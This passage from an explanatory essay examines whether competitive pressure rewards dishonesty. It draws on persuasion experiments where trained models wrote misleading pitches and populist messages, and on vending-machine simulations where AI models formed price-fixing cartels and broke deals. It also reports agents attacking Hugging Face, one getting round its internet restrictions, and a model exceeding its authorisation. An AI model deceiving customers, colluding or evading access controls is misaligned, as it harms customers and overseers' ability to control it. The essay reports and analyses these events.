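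The dishonesty also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the personalities with simple descriptions of traits such as age, sex, education and income, training still helped the models win, but it didn't increase every kind of bad behaviour. Misleading sales pitches rose by 18% on average and populism by 19%, while disinformation in the election task didn't change on average and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media fell slightly.

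A seller's long-run success also depends on what it does with the income from its extra customers. A seller that wins 56% of customers every day has about 1.27 times as many as its rival, and that ratio stays the same however long the contest lasts. The advantage compounds only if the seller uses the extra income to win a still larger share, for instance by buying more advertising. Distrust could also compound against the seller as more customers learned not to believe it.

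### Price deals between vending machines

El and Zou's models wrote single messages, which had no later consequences for them. Vending-Bench, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, lasts longer. In the current version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of which try to cheat it. The headline score is an average over five runs.

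Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, turned \$500 into just over \$8,000 on average, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro made just under \$5,500. In a competitive version, where several models run machines at the same location, Claude formed a price-fixing cartel.

Later models behaved similarly. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on a busy street in San Francisco and could email one another under false names. They began to coordinate prices once they learned they would be competing. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, \$11,182.

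The results don't show that the least scrupulous model earns the most. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the deal it had proposed and finished behind Opus 5. Distill Intelligence, a site that tracks news about AI companies, reports that another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs and still underperformed. The models also differ in how well they plan, negotiate and manage stock, and any of these skills could affect their earnings more than honesty does. A fairer test would run the same model with instructions that allow price-fixing and with instructions that forbid it, then compare the balances.

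Breaking a price deal may not pay. Suppose two rival vending machines stand side by side, each drink costs the seller \$1, and 100 customers come every day. If both sellers charge \$3, each sells 50 drinks and makes \$100 a day. If one cuts its price to \$2.90, it sells all 100 drinks and makes \$190. The next day the other seller responds, and a price war takes both down to \$1.20, where each makes \$10 a day. Compared with keeping the deal, the cheat gains \$90 on the first day and loses \$90 on every day of the price war. Cheating pays if the other seller is slow to notice or if the contest is about to end.

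Keeping the deal earns the owners more, at the customers' expense. Competitors with simple objectives cooperate easily in this case because they both want money and can easily see each other's prices. Outside a simulation, a cartel also risks fines and prison sentences for its managers. Whether a seller gains by dropping its standards therefore depends a lot on how regulators and customers respond, and a simulated year scored by its final balance can leave out most of that response.

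### Pausing while others might not

AI companies face a version of the civilisation's problem with dangerous technologies, since a company that stops to make its systems safer may fall behind one that doesn't. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

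This is fairly direct evidence that competition weakens promises of caution. It is weaker evidence that competition makes firms act less cautiously, because Anthropic did hold back later that year. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI also paused training after some of its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models and a longer delay to its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. In September, after another agent got round restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training until it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters (2026) then reported, in *OpenAI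 shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

OpenAI's revenue apparently kept growing during this period. Press reports put it at more than \$40 billion a year in mid-August and, citing unnamed sources, at nearly \$70 billion in late September. Even if both figures are right, they don't rule out lost sales from the pauses. Customers in September were paying for models that OpenAI had already trained, and a pause in training delays the next model, so any lost sales would come later.

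A company's growth also doesn't show how much faster it might have grown. If revenue rises by 10% a month when it would otherwise have risen by 12%, then after a year revenue will have more than tripled but will still be about 19% lower than it would have been.

A single pause may still be a small, one-time loss. If a company's revenue doubles every year and a two-week pause only delays its growth by two weeks, its revenue will stay about 2.6% lower than it would have been. But if new dangers force it to pause for two weeks every year while its rivals never pause, it loses nearly 4% of its growing time each year, and the gap compounds. It loses no share to rivals that pause for just as long.

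A company that cared only about its own long-run value might also have paused, because OpenAI's agents had broken into another business and more such incidents could bring lawsuits, new laws and lost customers. We therefore can't tell from the pauses how much profit either company would give up for safety alone, which is what separates the civilisation from the paperclip agent.

### Gaps too small to measure

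A difference between competitors can be too small to detect in ten years of data and still decide a contest that lasts thousands of years. Suppose a typical company's growth varies randomly from year to year, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 394 companies over ten years, as in the Danish data, researchers could estimate the average growth rate to within about 0.3 points. They would have trouble telling a gap of less than about 0.6 points from chance, and more trouble if bad years hit all the companies together.

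Suppose foundation-owned companies grow 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly than their rivals. They would fall behind by about 1% after ten years and by a factor of about 148 after 5,000 years. A finding of "no significant difference" in performance is therefore good news for a company's survival over the century, but it can neither establish nor rule out the kind of gap that would matter to a civilisation with a very long future.

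The penalties for bad behaviour may also change over such periods. A company that cheats today has to deal with courts, journalists and customers. Its employees may also resign or report it, because even a firm devoted entirely to profit employs people who want other things. A paperclip agent that ran its factories with machines would have no such employees, and if most of its trading partners were machines too, they might object to broken contracts but little else.
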